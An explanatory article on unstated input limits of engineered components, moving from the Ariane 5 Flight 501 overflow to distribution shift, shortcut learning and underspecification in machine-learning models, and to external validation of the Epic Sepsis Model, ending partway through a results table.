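# Unstated Operating Limits of Machine-Learning Components

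## How did an unstated input limit destroy the first Ariane 5?

A learned component is part of a larger system, and engineers fit its behaviour to data instead of writing it by hand. Examples include the model that marks suspicious areas on a chest X-ray and the speech recogniser inside a translation app. Such components tend to work well on inputs like those their developers used for training and testing, and less predictably on others. Developers seldom record the boundary between these two kinds of input, so a company that builds the component into a product can cross an operating limit without knowing it exists.

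Hand-written software can also have unstated limits, and the standard example is the loss of the first Ariane 5. The new European launcher took off from Kourou, French Guiana, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at about 3,700 metres, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. Estimates of the cost differ. Furniss, writing for FlightGlobal, valued the four Cluster science satellites on board at more than $500 million. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at 1.9 billion French francs, then about $370 million, plus a year's delay to the programme.

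The part that failed was the inertial reference system (SRI, after its French initials), which uses laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to work out which way the rocket is pointing and how fast it is moving. The SRI is a component in the usual engineering sense, because a supplier built it and an integrator, here the prime contractor, fitted it into the launcher. It sends its results to the main on-board computer, which steers the engine nozzles, so the SRI is upstream and the main computer is downstream. A component's interface consists of the guarantees it provides to neighbouring components and the conditions it requires of them. The interface includes data types and formats, as well as assumptions, which are much easier to leave out.

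The SRI's inputs are the rocket's movements. Its operating envelope is the set of conditions under which it is supposed to work and has been shown to work. Its input distribution describes which movements it measures and how often each kind occurs. The older Ariane 4 carried the same type of unit, and the rocket's horizontal velocity stayed low during the first 40 seconds of every flight. Moving the SRI to Ariane 5 produced a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a component receives in use and the data its developers trained or tested it on.

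### The chain of events

The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed a nine-member Inquiry Board within days. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the accident to a routine that served no purpose at the time.

Before launch, an SRI has to find the directions of gravity and north. An alignment routine does this while the rocket stands still on the pad. Once the rocket moves, the results are meaningless because the routine treats the movement as sensor error. Ariane 4's designers still let the routine run into the flight, in case the countdown was held between 9 and 5 seconds before launch. If the routine was still active, controllers could restart the count without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more, and so could still use a short launch window. The designers had the routine run for 50 seconds from the start of the SRI's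 flight mode because the ground equipment needed that long to take back full control. Controllers used the feature once, in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence, so it did not need the feature. The project kept it for commonality, and the Board presumed this was because engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well. On Ariane 5, flight mode began 3 seconds before H0, when the main engine's ignition sequence starts. The routine would therefore run until about 47 seconds after H0, roughly 40 seconds into the flight.

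The routine calculated horizontal bias (BH), which indicates how precise the alignment is over time and depends on the horizontal velocity that the sensors measure. The program stored BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 4's trajectory kept BH well within that range. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so BH exceeded the range 36.7 seconds after H0.

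The failed conversion raised an exception, a signal that a program cannot carry out an instruction. The code did not handle this exception, so the unit followed a general rule in the SRI's specification, which required it to report the failure on the databus, store the circumstances in memory and shut down its processor. The rule was sensible for a random hardware fault, because the rocket carried two SRIs and the second could take over. But both units ran the same software and measured the same motion, so the same error stopped both, the backup first and the active unit about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then had no working SRI to switch to.

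The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern over the databus, and the main computer processed it as flight data. Read that way, the pattern indicated a large attitude deviation that had not happened. The computer swung the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine to their limits to correct it. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, and the boosters tore away from the main stage. The self-destruct system then fired as designed, about ten seconds before the alignment routine was due to end.

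So the interface failed twice. First, an input value lay outside the range that the designers of the SRI's software had assumed. Then the SRI output an error report in an acceptable format, and the main computer had no means of distinguishing it from a measurement.

### Why nobody saw the limit

The engineers who designed the SRI's software knew that such conversions could fail. But every check takes processor time, and they aimed to keep the load on the SRI's processor to a maximum of 80%. They went through each operation that could raise an exception and identified seven variables at risk of this error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH.

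A few lines of code would have protected the conversion of BH. A French article on LinuxFr, *bogues de logiciel et bogues de management 737 max et autres catastrophes*, reproduces the code for the corresponding vertical quantity. That code computes a 32-bit value and compares it with the two 16-bit bounds; if the value lies outside them, it substitutes the nearest number that fits. The line for BH, shown in Miné's lecture slides *Introduction* (2012), multiplies the quantity by a scaling factor and converts the product straight to 16 bits without comparing it with the bounds.

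The engineers justified leaving the three variables unprotected on the grounds that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That conclusion held for Ariane 4, but the analysis behind it may not have been thorough. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) treats it as a correct analysis that a new trajectory made invalid. Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, likewise called the decision right when the engineers made it and wrong once the requirements changed. But Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to examine the unprotected variables, and concluded that the designers had not fully understood what values BH might take after lift-off.

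The justification was also very hard to find. The source code did not mention it. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision, and nobody had set out to hide the assumption, but the project had produced so much documentation that an outside reviewer was unlikely to find it.

The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the SRI's requirements and specification. This seems the most damaging choice of all, because it meant that no document brought together two facts that were alarming only in combination. The supplier's side knew that BH had to fit into 16 bits, and the integrator's side knew how fast the new rocket would move sideways.

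### Why the tests missed it

The supplier tested the SRI rigorously as a piece of equipment, under harsher environmental conditions than those expected on Ariane 5. No test covered Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory together. Engineers could have run such a test on the ground by feeding in simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The Board had no doubt that this would have exposed the fault. The supplier did not run the test mainly because the specification did not include the trajectory and so did not require it.

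A second opportunity to find the overflow came at the integrator's simulation facility, where engineers simulated the complete mission many times, with normal trajectories, degraded trajectories and equipment failures. The tests included much of the real equipment, but they used software models of the SRIs, which would not necessarily reproduce the real unit's overflow. The project had originally planned to include the real SRIs and feed them artificial sensor signals. It dropped that plan in 1992. It argued that the SRIs should count as fully qualified at equipment level, that the test electronics could not match the precision of the real sensors, that real equipment cannot simulate its own failure modes, and that the SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond while the simulator worked in steps of 6.

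Lions accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision wrong, because a system test should check the whole system for its particular use and some loss of precision would have been acceptable. The first argument is the weakest, because the equipment tests used to justify leaving the real SRI out of the system test had not covered the Ariane 5 flight. Previous service on Ariane 4 gave people confidence in the SRI but did not supply the missing evidence. According to Furniss, the manager of the Cluster project said that management had refused to approve a system test when it decided to use the Ariane 4 equipment.

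After the accident, investigators ran the SRI software on a computer with the actual trajectory of flight 501. The simulation reproduced the chain of events.

### What the Board asked for

The Board noticed that the SRI's specification did not list the operational restrictions that resulted from its design choices. It called such a list a "declaration of limitation" and wrote that it should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. Wes Groleau, a software engineer who joined the later debate, explained that such a restriction, unlike a requirement, does not come from the customer. It is a by-product of the particular design chosen, so only the designer is in a position to write it down.

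Several of the fourteen items in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* follow from this. R4 calls for a qualification review of every item of equipment that contains software, with all restrictions on use made explicit to the reviewers. R10 calls for trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. R12 calls for justification documents to receive the same attention as code, and for better ways of keeping the two consistent. R5, which is quoted less often, asks reviewers to identify the flight software's implicit assumptions about the values that equipment will supply and check them against the equipment's restrictions. R3 instead forbids any sensor to stop sending its best-effort data, so that a violated assumption need not cut off the unit's output.

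ESA accepted all the recommendations. The plan in its *Ariane 501* (1996) included switching off the alignment function after lift-off, ending the processor shutdown and running real trajectories through the SRI's electronics. Under the plan, equipment teams would also systematically tell system engineers how each item behaves, both normally and in failure, and system engineers would tell equipment teams how the rocket uses the item in flight. The trajectory missing for the SRI was information that system engineers should have given the equipment team, which a declaration of limitation does not cover.

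### The dispute over the cause

Almost everyone accepted the Board's account of what had happened, but they disagreed about what kind of error it was. Nuseibeh joked that programmers saw a programming error, designers a design error, test engineers a lack of testing, and project managers poor management. He added that the people making these claims were researchers, and that practitioners were much less willing to accept the blame. The labels matter because each implies a remedy, and the remedies would have put the missing information in different places.

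Jézéquel and Meyer considered the fault a reuse error. The requirement that the horizontal bias (BH) fit into 16 bits was stated in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. Their remedy is "design by contract", in which each routine has a precondition, a formal statement of what its input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which states what the routine then delivers. Eiffel, the programming language Meyer's company worked with, has both built in. The conversion routine would have begun with a line requiring that the horizontal bias not exceed a stated maximum. Tools would have copied that line into the documentation, and a quality team would have checked every call against it and found the mismatch with Ariane 5. Jézéquel and Meyer concluded that this would "probably" have prevented the crash.

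Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight-control software for military aircraft since 1984, took the proposal apart in Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. The precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer had printed was itself wrong. It took an integer as its input, whereas the program failed in the act of producing an integer from a floating-point number, so the error would have struck before the check. It set no lower bound, although a large negative value would have overflowed just the same. It also left open how to compute the maximum if the program scaled the value before converting it. The line that Miné reproduces shows that the program did exactly this. It divides BH by a constant, call it c, so the condition for a safe conversion is roughly

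−32,768 ≤ BH / c ≤ 32,767,

and the largest permissible BH is about 32,767 × c. Someone who wrote 32,767 into the contract as the maximum bias would have stated the wrong limit unless c happened to equal 1.

A careful programmer could fix these slips in the example, but Garlington's other objections would still apply. The team had judged an overflow so improbable that it left the conversion unprotected, and people do not reliably write down conditions they believe cannot fail. Even if the code had stated a bound on BH, reviewers at the supplier would have had no Ariane 5 trajectory in the specification to compare it with. Switching the checks on during testing would not have helped either, because no test fed the trajectory to the real unit. Garlington preferred the integrated system test because it does not depend on anyone suspecting BH in advance.

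Jézéquel collected the reactions on a web page, where Robert Dewar, an advocate of the rival language Ada, agreed that complete interface requirements are a good idea but found the claim for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing". Jézéquel's reply was more modest than "probably yes" and much easier to defend. He said that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new setting.

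Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, thought that both sides were looking for the cause in the wrong place. He distinguished variables internal to a program, whose range a programmer can fix, from those that depend on the outside world, whose range follows from physics. BH is of the second kind because it depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, about which a programmer has no special knowledge. If the supplier had built the same conversion as a circuit, also with 16 bits, the flight would have failed in the same way and the Board would have had to call it a hardware error. On this view, the people responsible for the launcher as a whole should have listed every such variable, asked a flight engineer for its range on Ariane 5, and stated when each task may run. Le Lann also criticized the backup, because identical units guard against random breakdowns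 but a design fault disables every one of them.

In a later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann reduced all this to a single root cause. He argued that the alignment task should not have been running after lift-off and that any Ariane 5 engineer would have known this. Flights 502 and 503 succeeded with the task switched off. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in accident analysis at Bielefeld University, called the argument compelling in *The Ariane 5 Failure*, but later qualified it in *Ariane notes* (2005). Drawing on a paper by Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Board, he reported that the SRI requirements were written before anyone knew that Ariane 5 would not need a quick realignment. Someone would have had to revisit the requirements after learning what Le Lann thought was obvious.

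According to O'Halloran's paper, the original Ariane 4 unit had mechanical gyroscopes and software written in assembler, a low-level language. Engineers rewrote the software in Ada for a new unit with laser gyroscopes, but kept a requirement that probably made sense only for the mechanical ones. The Board found that the Ariane 5 unit was practically the same, software included, as one then flying on Ariane 4, so Ladkin went too far in concluding that no software had been reused. Still, an assumption can survive a complete rewrite of the code if nobody has written down the reason for it.

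Of these remedies, testing with the real trajectory has the best evidence behind it, because the investigators in effect ran that test after the crash and saw the failure happen. The arguments for contracts and for better system engineering both depend on what a reviewer would have noticed, which no experiment can now settle. These two remedies also have more in common than their advocates allowed. To find the fault on paper, someone needed both a precondition on BH, giving the values the component could handle, and the range of horizontal velocity the rocket would produce.

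### A limit that a reader of the code could find

No one in this argument doubted that the limit could be found. A programmer looking at the conversion can see the 16-bit type, look up the scaling constant, work out the largest BH that fits, and use the formula for BH to find the corresponding velocity. Software can do much of this work. Miné explains static analysis, in which one program examines another without running it and tracks the interval in which each variable can lie. For example, if X lies between 0 and 1,000, and a loop starts I at 0 and adds 2 while I is smaller than X, the analyser derives that I stays between 0 and 1,000. Astrée, an analyser from the École normale supérieure in Paris, combines about 40 such methods and has proved that flight software for the Airbus A340-300 and A380 contains no run-time errors of this type. The analyser can check every conversion in a program,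 but someone must first supply the range of the inputs, which for the SRI means the trajectory.

A trained model has no line of code that corresponds to the conversion of BH. Its program is a long series of multiplications and additions that returns an answer for any array of numbers of the right size, whether the X-ray comes from a scanner like those in the training data or from one that works quite differently. An analyser may be able to prove that none of the arithmetic overflows, but that proof does not show where the answers stop being correct, because this depends on how new inputs compare with the training data, which the code does not contain.

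## Why does a learned component have no written input specification?

Developers usually turn to machine learning when they cannot write down the rule they want a program to follow. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, but almost anyone can label the photographs that contain one, so the labelled photographs take the place of a written specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the set of training examples as a learned component's specification, and adds that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers have to assume that an input between known examples should get an answer between theirs.

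Ordinary specifications have gaps too, but a reader can usually see which conditions they cover. A folder of 100,000 training photographs has no list of the conditions it covers. If the photographs all came from one make of camera, the developers may never have noticed, and nobody can tell from the folder whether the camera matters more or less than the weather or the season.

### What a test score promises

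To train a model, developers choose a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss ℓ, which measures how bad a wrong answer is. A program adjusts the weights until the average loss on the training examples is small. The developers then measure the loss on a test set, which is usually a random part of the same data that they kept out of training. If P is the distribution of the collected data, X an input, Y its correct label and f the model, the test estimates the expected loss

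R_P(f) = E_{(X,Y)~P} [ℓ(f(X), Y)].

When a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0, this is just the error rate. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as a contract about the model's average performance on future data from P. In use, however, the inputs come from some other distribution Q, and the user experiences

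R_Q(f) = E_{(X,Y)~Q} [ℓ(f(X), Y)],

which the contract does not cover.

A model that has stopped learning gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so on any particular input it is either always right or always wrong. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses this to write the probability of failure as

Pr(failure) = Σ_x 1_f(x) · Pr(x),

where 1_f(x) is 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs. The first factor belongs to the model and the second to the place where someone uses it. An accuracy figure combines the two, and nobody can separate them again from the figure alone.

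Take an invented classifier that recognises vehicles in road photographs. It is right on 98% of day images and 60% of night images. If a fraction d of the images come from daytime, its accuracy in per cent is

98d + 60(1 − d) = 60 + 38d.

The supplier tests the component on a collection with 95% day images and reports 96.1% accuracy. An integrator connects it to a camera that runs around the clock and takes half its images at night, and gets 79%. The 17.1-point drop equals the decrease in the share of day images (0.45) times the accuracy gap between day and night images (38 points). The code, weights and data types have not changed, and the supplier had tested both kinds of image.

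An integrator who needs 90% accuracy can use this classifier only where about four-fifths of the images were taken in daytime. Unlike Ariane's 16-bit limit, which a single value of the horizontal bias could exceed, this operating limit applies to the proportion of daytime images, so no single photograph can violate it.

Gaps like the one between 98% and 60% arise easily. According to the National Academies, statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. If night images make up 5% of the data, even a large improvement on them barely changes the average.

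### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution over inputs and labels can change in several ways, and the usual classification follows from the two ways of factorising it:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the standard definitions, which in the notation used here are:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
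|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) ≠ Q(X) | P(Y \| X) = Q(Y \| X) |
| Label shift | P(Y) ≠ Q(Y) | P(X \| Y) = Q(X \| Y) |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X) ≠ Q(Y \| X) | P(X) = Q(X) |

The day-and-night example is covariate shift, because a photograph of a lorry still shows a lorry when the share of photographs taken at night changes. Label shift would occur in a chest X-ray system during an outbreak if pneumonia became more common but looked the same on each scan. Diagnosis infers a cause from its effects, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that this way of dividing up the distribution suits such tasks. Concept shift would occur if doctors adopted a stricter definition of a disease, so that the same scan needed a different label.

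Covariate shift changes only how often different inputs occur, so answers that were right stay right. Concept shift makes some of those answers wrong while the inputs look the same, so no check on the inputs alone can detect it. Real changes usually combine the two. A new hospital, for example, may have a different scanner, sicker patients and different diagnostic habits.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), like earlier work, seeks to bound a component's error under the deployment distribution Q by its error under the training distribution P plus a measure of the shift between them. But a supplier can estimate only the error under P, because the size of the shift depends on Q, which the supplier may never see.

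### Intended, sampled and correct inputs

When people say that a component "handles" certain inputs, they may mean any of three sets. The intended inputs are those the designers want it to handle, such as road photographs taken at any hour and in any weather. The sampled inputs are the kinds that occur in the data, perhaps many day images, a few night images and none with snow. The correct inputs are those for which the model gives the right answer.

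None of these sets contains the others. A photograph of a snowy road is intended but not sampled, so it is an out-of-distribution input (one unlike those in the training data), though the model may still get it right. The model gets two in five night images wrong, even though they are both intended and sampled. A trained model's weights determine which inputs it gets right. A programmer could work out the set of correct inputs for Ariane's conversion, but for a task such as vision nobody can do this in practice. A test measures only the share of one sample that the model gets right.

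Test evidence therefore supports a claim about a component's validated range, meaning the inputs, with their frequencies, on which its performance has been tested. A description that leaves out the frequencies can be true but misleading. A supplier could honestly describe the invented classifier as "tested on day and night images", and an integrator could reasonably conclude that it works at night. There might also be little evidence about its performance at night. A test set of 1,000 images would include only 50 taken at night, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way around the 60%.

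### Shortcuts

A model can also be right for reasons that hold only in the sampled data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had been classifying by location.

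At least three rules would have passed the original test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues describe such rules as nested sets. Of all possible rules, some fit the training data; of those, some also pass a test on similar data; and of those, only some match what the designers intended. A shortcut is a rule that passes the test on similar data but fails when the data differ systematically. Nothing in the training images favoured shape over location, so fitting them more carefully could not have ensured that the model learned shape. A different model design could have helped. A convolutional network processes every part of an image in the same way, so it could not have used location as a shortcut here.

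*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested whether larger models and more varied data make shortcuts rare, using 194 public models that match images to text. One of its tests, UrbanCars, uses artificial images in which a city car or a country car stands against an urban or rural background, beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. Each model's score was its lowest accuracy on any combination of car, background and object. Two models with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, scored 86.4% and 31.2%.

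Model size correlated well with ImageNet accuracy (0.68) but hardly at all with the UrbanCars score (0.05). The choice of training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute that gap to filtering alone. That claim is too strong because the averages cover different kinds of model, but comparisons between models of the same design also favored filtered data. The largest of these models had 3.6 billion parameters, and the images are composites, so the results are weak evidence of how often today's largest systems fail on ordinary photographs. They do show that a buyer who chose among these models by ImageNet score would have had almost no warning of a poor UrbanCars score.

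### Equal scores, different behaviour

One explanation of such failures is that the training data did not match the application. In a well-known case, a model trained on skin-cancer images came to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected. No model could get the best possible score on those data without using the marks, because they carried information that was not otherwise in the picture.

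D'Amour and colleagues argued that this explanation is incomplete. Two models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, which a mismatch in the data alone would not explain. The researchers called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but behave differently on other data.

In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their accuracy on the ImageNet test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the clean images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

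The same thing happened with a medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The researchers also compared two versions' predicted probabilities with how often disease was present. The results looked nearly identical for the four familiar camera types and clearly different for the new one. Only 287 test images came from the new camera type, but the difference in how much accuracy varied was larger than chance would easily explain.

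In the ImageNet experiment, the pixelation did far more damage than the choice of seed. All the copies did badly, and some did somewhat worse than others. A speech recognition case is more worrying. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model six times using the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The word error rates on held-out audiobooks differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on audiobooks did worst.

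All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Small variations in the hardware's arithmetic could also make the runs differ. Most of the spread remained when dropout was switched off, so the order of the recordings was probably the main cause. Extending the data to 960 hours, with more varied speech, weakened the seed's effect on most measures of unequal treatment between groups of speakers but did not remove it. The study covers one family of models and only six seeds, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

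Underspecification weakens the idea that training data can serve as a specification. Even with every training example and the full training program, an integrator would not know how the delivered model behaves on a new camera, because the same materials could have produced a different model with the same test score. For the same reason, retraining a component may change its behaviour in the conditions where the integrator uses it, even if the supplier reports an unchanged test result.

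### What developers tell each other about inputs

An integrator could still get some of the missing information in other ways, and two studies looked at what developers need to know and fail to get. In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?* (2023), Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues applied design by contract, the remedy Jézéquel and Meyer had proposed after Ariane 5, to four popular machine-learning libraries. They read 1,565 discussions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, each with a question and an accepted answer, and extracted 413 informal contracts for library functions.

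The most common kind of contract, at 28%, restricted the value of a single argument. Another 16% required a program to make calls in a certain order once it had made some earlier call, and 15% concerned data types peculiar to machine learning. One contract, for instance, requires two arrays to hold the same type of number before a program multiplies them. An unacceptable input value was the most common root cause of violations, about 57% of which crashed the program.

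None of the categories covers how often different kinds of input occur. The nearest case is a rule that programmers must rescale the data before using a certain type of classifier. This doesn't show that programmers don't need contracts about input frequencies, because Khairunnesa and colleagues studied the correct use of library functions and did not set out to assess whether the resulting models were reliable. Their source also favours faults that people notice. Programmers can post an error message on a forum when a program crashes, but they may not notice that a classifier has slipped from 96% to 79%.

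For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya of the Software Engineering Institute interviewed 20 practitioners about cases in which one team's wrong assumption caused trouble that shared information would have prevented. They counted 140 such mismatches and 232 pieces of missing information. The largest group, 36%, concerned the trained model, including its test cases, specification and known limitations. Another 8% concerned the data in operation, and 6% concerned the training data.

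Within those two groups, the reported percentages imply that about ten of the 232 items were statistics describing the data, seven for operational data and three for training data. Eleven more concerned the origin of the raw data, such as when and where it was collected. These numbers are small, but the interviewees could report only the mismatches they had discovered. Software engineers also told Lewis and colleagues that the test data they received from data scientists lacked out-of-distribution inputs, so the usual handover would not have exposed this kind of problem. In a follow-up survey, 31 practitioners generally ranked information about the training data low in importance, even though the interviews had shown that teams without it could not detect changes in their inputs.

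Later interviews suggest that the habit goes beyond data. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners and found that they form assumptions independently of one another, often deal with them only in response to events, and record them "nebulously".

### Can someone write the requirement afterwards?

Researchers have tried to supply the missing specification for perception components. This is difficult because a logical specification refers to objects and properties, but a vision component receives an array of pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposed giving up the usual specification languages for such components while keeping their useful properties: a formal meaning, limits that a person can grasp by examining the specification, and the possibility of automated reasoning. A folder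 of images lacks the second property, because nobody can grasp its limits by looking through it. Specifying the data is also difficult. An interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) explained that it is hard to identify the relevant features and ensure the quality of the data in advance.

A more concrete proposal uses human sight as the standard. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) requires that a change to an image that does not affect people's judgement should not affect the component's output either. The researchers altered photographs in eight ways, including blur, frost and brightness, and scored each change from 0 (invisible or an improvement) to 1. About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each image contained a car. For each type of change, the researchers found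 the level t at which human accuracy dropped significantly. The component must then be at least as accurate on images altered by no more than t as it is on the originals.

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Models trained on ImageNet missed the accuracy requirement by at most about half a percentage point, while those trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, missed it by 0.8 to 8 points.

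The method is useful because it turns a vague expectation into a test that a supplier can run. If darkening a day image resembles nightfall closely enough, the brightness test would have exposed the weakness of the invented classifier. But the requirement covers altered versions of images from one distribution, and Hu and colleagues state that its thresholds do not apply to another. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on CIFAR-10. They also assumed that all strengths of each change are equally likely, and acknowledged that heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. So someone must still specify which images the component will receive. Human judgement is also a less neutral standard than it seems. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed that human bias can affect how researchers interpret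 such comparisons.

Pai starts with the harm that a failure could cause, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Aviation rules allow a minor failure of this kind about once in 1,000 flight hours. A safety analysis uses that figure to derive a limit of 2 in 10,000 flights for missed signs, and then to derive how often the detector may miss a sign in a single image. The calculation assumes that an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight. At airports with more of them, the same detector would miss more signs per flight and could exceed the limit. The analysis still depends on the input distribution, but the assumption about it is written down, so an integrator can compare it with the airports in question.

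The National Academies recommend dividing the intended conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, each with a target accuracy and a data requirement. An integrator who knows that a classifier scores 98% by day and 60% by night can then calculate its accuracy for any mixture of the two. However, each scenario is itself a mixture. The 60% might be an average of 85% on lit streets and 35% on unlit roads, in equal numbers, and an integrator whose system runs on unlit country roads would get 35%. A finer catalogue would separate these cases, but only if somebody had thought of street lighting. The National Academies concede that the approach assumes the training data vary in every way that will matter, and that nobody can check this before the system is in use.

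## How do clinical prediction models perform at hospitals they were not built on?

A hospital that buys a prediction model can check it against its own patients, because it eventually learns who fell ill. Researchers call this external validation when the data come from places or people that played no part in building the model. Several teams have done this for models that predict sepsis, a severe immune response to infection. Sepsis kills about 270,000 people a year in the United States, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague, so hospitals would like software to warn them of sepsis.

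One of the most widely used of these models is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, an American company whose software stores patients' medical records. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes. The hospital chooses a threshold, and a score that reaches it triggers an alert.

### Measures of performance

Researchers usually summarise such a model by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not:

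AUROC = Pr(S_sepsis > S_no sepsis),

where a tie counts as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

Three other measures depend on the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not trigger one. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is what nurses responding to them notice.

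Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match the rates at which patients develop the condition. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients each a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them develop it. A model can have a high AUROC and poor calibration, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a hospital that kept its old threshold would get far fewer alerts.

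### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic built version 1 from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations, which it did not name. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the sum into a risk. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in documentation that only customers can read. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and US law did not require the Food and Drug Administration to review it first.

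Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a widely used proprietary sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). It triggered alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 12% involved sepsis (the positive predictive value).

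Epic disputed the findings. In a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold suitable for a rapid response team but not for ward doctors and nurses. It also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Epic told Pew that the researchers had also defined sepsis differently and had ignored two published studies of the model.

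The point about the threshold is weak because 6 was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases than the 1,709 already missed. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Identifying the 183 patients is a real benefit, but the hospital would have had to respond to 38 alerts for each of them.

The point about definitions is much stronger. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted the cases hospitals billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the US public health and Medicare authorities. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition imprecise and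 of little clinical use.

Epic also had evidence about treatment times, which an AUROC does not measure. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company reported that MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, had used the model to give emergency patients with sepsis their antibiotics almost an hour sooner. A model that ranks patients only moderately well may still help if its alerts make staff act earlier.

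### Epic's other models

The Michigan result may have been specific to that hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) searched three databases for studies published between January 2018 and August 2025 that externally validated any Epic model. It pooled the AUROCs from 22 studies with more than 2.3 million patients, using a random-effects model, which assumes that the true AUROC differs from site to site.

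| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled external AUROC | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
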